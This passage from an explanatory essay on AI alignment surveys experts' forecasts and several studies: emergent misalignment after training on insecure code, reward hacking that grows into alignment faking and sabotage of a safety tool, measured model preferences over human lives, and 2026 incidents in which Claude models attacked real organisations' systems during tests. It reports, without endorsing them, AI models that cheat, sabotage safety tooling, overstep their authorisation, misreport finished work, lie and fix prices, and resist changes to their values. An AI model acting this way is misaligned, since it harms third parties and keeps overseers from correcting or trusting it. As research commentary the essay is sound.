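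Garriga-Alonso and Leike make similar predictions about more capable systems. Garriga-Alonso expects that each well-behaved model will help supervise a slightly more capable successor, and that models that have learned to accept correction will keep accepting it. Leike thinks present methods can produce a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as people do, and that such models could then work out how to align a superintelligence, which he calls an unsolved problem.

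Evan Hubinger also works at Anthropic and agrees that current models are "pretty well aligned", but in the post itself, from November 2025, he predicts that the problem will get much harder. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which it might, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of the problem | Hubinger's probability |
|---|---|
| Pre-training alone produces a misaligned agent | 5–10%, since lowered to 1–5% |
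| Reinforcement learning picks out misaligned characters | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks creates misaligned agents | 20–25% |

If the three were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between 29 and 39 per cent, using the lowered figure.

He argues that a model's ability changes which characters training favours. A weak model plays a brilliant schemer badly, so the schemer scores poorly and training discards it, but a stronger model can play the part well. The bad characters researchers have found so far are easy to catch because they blackmail people and write down their plans, but later ones may be subtler.

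Hubinger was more worried about training AI on long tasks. Training an AI to run a business for years, for example, would reward it for gathering money and influence. With enough training of this kind, developers might create an agent with its own long-term goals instead of drawing out a character the model had learned from human text. Most such agents would have a reason to fake good behaviour. Hubinger thought this had not yet happened because there had been little such training.

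Garriga-Alonso objects that human text contains no real superintelligence for a model to imitate, so an attempt at one would mostly produce clever-sounding nonsense. Hubinger answers that the change would be gradual, and that a misaligned model would not need to defeat humanity by itself if it could sabotage safety research and pass its goals on to a successor. He also fears that supervision will get harder because progress is exponential, so each model is further ahead of the last. Another commenter replies that whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. If the longest task a model can do goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, the gap grows in hours, but each model is still only twice as good as the one before, and nobody knows whether the difference in hours or the ratio matters for supervision.

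Yudkowsky disagrees with Hubinger even about current models. Hubinger imagined comparing what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want if they could learn and reflect for much longer, and said he would probably pick Claude. Yudkowsky replied that Opus had come "not more than one millionth" of the way towards matching the average person. He expects that, given unlimited options, none of the real preferences of the network playing Opus would lead to what humans would want. He supported this by referring readers to his earlier writing on alignment, not with evidence about Opus.

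Hubinger thought that Claude would probably defer to what people would want on reflection. A critic replied that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do the same. But a rock can't act on the answer, and an AI that could act on it and reliably kept asking would be most of what developers need. The dispute is therefore about whether the AI would keep asking once it had better ways to get what it wanted.

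The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if an AI acts nicely 95 per cent of the time, we can't conclude that it is 95 per cent nice, because an AI with few options has many reasons to behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the good conduct to end once an AI can reshape the world, and they doubt that a preference for helping people would survive the AI reflecting on and changing itself. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the underlying fear that an AI will have a "tangle of strange, inhuman drives" that happens to earn high scores in training.

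Expert opinion has become more optimistic, but not completely. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, of the British government's research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that present models aren't well aligned, because they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check.

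### Insecure code and hostile conversation

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues shows that a small amount of further training can change a model's character. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 invented programming tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no such answers. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the retrained model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

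Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user wanted for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither made the models hostile. So insecure code alone was not enough to make a model hostile, and the context in which it learned to write that code also mattered.

The persona selection model explains this by treating each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In a simplified version,

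odds of a malicious character after an example = odds before × P(reply, if malicious) / P(reply, if helpful).

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious rather than helpful start at one in a million, and a malicious programmer is 100 times as likely as a helpful one to slip in a flaw that nobody asked for. Three examples of such flaws bring the odds to even. If the user has asked for a flaw to show to students, both programmers would supply it, so the example hardly changes the odds.

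Under this simple version, however, 6,000 examples should make it certain that the model is playing a villain, yet the model answered about 80 per cent of the unrelated questions acceptably. Perhaps the code fits other characters equally well, such as a careless programmer who means no harm. Training may also not follow the formula closely, and Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat training as purely updating on evidence.

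The 20 per cent figure applies to a selected set of questions, so it doesn't measure how the model would behave in ordinary use. No developer would deliberately train a product on 6,000 concealed security flaws. The effect appeared in several models but was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the press release, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

### Cheating that spreads

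Anthropic's study of November 2025 came closer to normal training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to get high scores without doing the work, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

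Further training on human preferences only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

The researchers then changed the instructions that accompanied the training. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse, while telling the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. A model that cheats despite a warning learns that it is the kind of character who breaks rules, but cheating with permission is little evidence of its character. Marks and colleagues compare the permitted case to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns from the applause to act rather than to bully.

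The experiment's hints made it far easier for the model to discover how to cheat, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would go wrong in this way. Giving permission during training also isn't fully reliable. In separate work on this, Anthropic found it hard to predict which wording would work best, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Anthropic still uses the method to train Claude, as a precaution against cheating that it fails to notice.

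### Hostile rather than indifferent

In both experiments, a recognisable villain replaced the helpful Assistant. The retrained GPT-4o talked about enslaving people, which gives human welfare a negative weight rather than none. If training had only removed the model's concern for people, it would probably have answered the unrelated questions with its usual knowledge and no regard for whether the advice helped anybody. Human writing contains many villains and few minds that see people only as material, so a model that stops playing one character may tend to take up another.

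This is evidence against the view that training on human text would likely produce strict indifference. It is hardly reassuring, though, because a powerful system that disliked people even slightly could be more dangerous than an indifferent one.

If a few thousand examples can displace a model's concern for human welfare, a similar amount of work may restore it, as Leike's experience suggests. But he notes that it would also be pretty easy to make an "evil version of Claude" that is just as capable as the real one. Human text seems to give a model a strong starting point, but one that further training can easily change.

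### Preferences that rank human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value by making them choose. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", showed pairs of them to 23 language models, and asked which of the two each model would prefer. The only answers allowed were "A" and "B". The researchers asked every question in both orders, then gave each event an average value μ and a spread σ that best fitted the model's choices through the formula

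P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Two events of equal value give 50 per cent.

The formula fitted larger models better. For the largest models, circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller among three cities, occurred in under 1 per cent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option they valued most over 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also had more similar values to one another, whichever company had made them. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping pre-training data, which would support the view that values come from the text.

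The values themselves were less comforting. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted the curve

value of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

for each country. If a is the same for two countries, N₁ lives in one are worth as much as N₂ in the other when

N₁ / N₂ = e<sup>(b₂ − b₁)/a</sup>.

GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it may deny such preferences if asked directly.

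These numbers need careful reading, because even a model that would rather treat all lives as equal has to pick one of the two options. The curve can also turn a slight preference into a large ratio. Suppose that a is 0.1, both spreads are 1, and the value of one life differs between two countries by 0.23. The formula then gives an exchange rate of e<sup>2.3</sup>, or about ten to one. But if the model had to choose between one life in each country, it would pick the favoured country only about 56 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also relied mainly on models' stated preferences, which may differ from what the models would do with real lives at stake.

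Taken at face value, the results show a distorted concern for people, because the models still count more lives saved as better. In the earlier notation, w is above zero but H has the wrong contents. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, which is good news. However, they were also more opposed to futures in which their values had changed, which would be a problem if a developer needed to correct the rate at which they trade American lives for Japanese ones.

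### Real systems attacked during tests

The nearest real case of disregard for people came in 2026, when Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission on four occasions. Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents in September. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake.

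Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, but it withdrew this explanation after a closer study. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, because believing they were in a simulation let them continue, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that real people might suffer. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked far less often. A third model, an unreleased one from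 Anthropic, stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it kept going.

This behavior suggests that the models had some concern for other people, but too little to outweigh finishing the task. A strictly indifferent system would not need to persuade itself that those people were imaginary, and would have no reason of its own to stop when it learned that they were real. People often do harm in the same way these models did, by avoiding a question whose answer might oblige them to stop.

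Alternatively, a model might reason this way because training had taught it that graders punish harm, in which case the excuse would be meant to satisfy the reader. Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which supports this reading. Reward-seeking of the kind measured in o3 could produce the same pattern without any concern for people.

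Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other AIs. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out an attack and the usual safeguards are on. Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it has asked METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

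### Whether more reinforcement learning weakens the inheritance

If concern comes from human text, it might fade as developers train models less on text and more on results. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human character. For example, systems that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues accept that a large enough increase in post-training could create this kind of agency in language models too.

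It isn't clear how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model and how much it brings out what was already there. A comment on Hubinger's post describes a test by Yue, Chen and colleagues, who gave models K attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For example, reinforcement learning might raise a model's chance of solving one problem from 30 to 90 per cent per attempt, but lower its chance on another from 2 per cent to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent on average and the original solves 16 per cent. With 200 attempts, the trained model still solves only the first problem, while the original almost always solves both. Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of reversal, which suggests that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. However, Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway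 and colleagues in which small language models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since these studies.

The evidence on character is mixed as well. Marks and colleagues have the impression that their model did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. Leike saw models improve while reinforcement learning kept growing, whereas o3 attended more to its grader over a run without safety training. Anthropic searched its own training runs for the biased reasoning behind the 2026 incidents and found that it did not become more common over a run. Adding more scenarios that target alignment reduced it.

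These results suggest that the mixture of tasks matters more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Training that rewards only success seems to erode models' concern for people, or at least to teach models to ignore it, while training that also rewards good conduct can counter this effect for now. All of this evidence comes from tasks that take hours or days, so it doesn't cover the case that worries Hubinger most, which is running a company for years.

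Such training might reward ruthlessness. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. If developers trained a model on that task and scored it by profit, they would reward both. They could tell the model that ruthlessness is allowed in the game, as Anthropic did with cheating, so that it doesn't come to see itself as dishonest. But the model would then have to tell a game from a real business, and in the 2026 incidents Claude models mistook the real internet for a simulation.
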